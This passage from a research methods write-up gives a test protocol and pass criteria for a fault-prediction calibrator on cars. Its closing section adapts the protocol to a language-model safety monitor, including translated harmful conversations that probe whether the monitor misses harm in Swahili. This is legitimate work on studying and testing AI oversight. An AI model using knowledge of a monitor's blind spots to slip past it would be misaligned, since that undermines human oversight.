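5. Record 40 drives per family, eight at each severity, and 100 harmless drives with sham faults or new surroundings. Mix the order and start each fault at a random time.
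6. Put a healthy car in a sample of the positions that the faulty cars reached, and replay the faults in open loop.
7. Run the analysis once and publish the result for every family.

With one-minute drives, the 500 main drives take just over eight hours of driving, plus the time to change faults and batteries.

The tolerance determines how many drives each family needs. Suppose sufficiency holds exactly, results vary between drives with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the training pool is large enough to add little error. With 20 drives, a family has an 82% chance of passing the equivalence test at a tolerance of 0.10, so all ten families would pass only 13% of the time. With 40 drives, each family has a 99% chance, and all ten would pass about 90% of the time.

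The pass criteria could be these:

| Question | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Do the scores add information? | Lower Brier score than both the shuffled scores and the constant temperature in at least nine of ten families |
| Do equal scores carry equal risk? | 90% interval within ±0.10 in all ten families, with matches for at least half of the moments in each |
| Do predictions follow severity? | Slope of at least 0.5 in at least nine families |
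| Do warnings come in time? | Alarms early enough to stop the car in 80% of the preventable cases where it leaves the track, and in no more than five of the 100 harmless drives |

If the scores were useless and each comparison were a coin toss, the calibrator would beat a given control in nine or more families about 1% of the time. The other limits are choices, and another operator might set them differently.

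A calibrator that meets every criterion except timely warnings is probably relying on a common effect, and it may still be useful on a slow car. One that beats the controls but fails the equal-risk test has useful scores that need recalibration for some faults. Even if all ten families pass, the earlier calculation shows that up to 26% of the families on the list could still fail. Lowering that limit to 10% would take 29 families and 1,160 faulty drives.

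### Changes for a language-model monitor

Most of the protocol also applies to monitoring conversations, with conversations replacing moments and kinds of misconduct replacing faults. Researchers would match conversations on the classifier's score and the anomaly score, then compare how many are harmful. People who can't see the monitor's scores should judge which conversations are harmful.

The shuffle needs more care because an anomaly score may depend on a conversation's length or topic. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) pairs a plain shuffle with one that keeps the overall mix of chosen words fixed. A monitor's developers could likewise swap scores only between conversations of similar length and topic.

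Feng and colleagues' benchmark already covers three of the four cells. Translating its familiar harmful conversations into Swahili would fill the fourth. The translations would test whether the 20 harmless Swahili examples that stopped the monitor's false alarms also made it miss harm in that language.

Unlike a single reply, an assistant that uses tools runs in a closed loop where drift can build up, because each call changes what it reads next. Warning time is then the number of steps between the alarm and the harmful call, and the monitor has to score the conversation at every step instead of once at the end.
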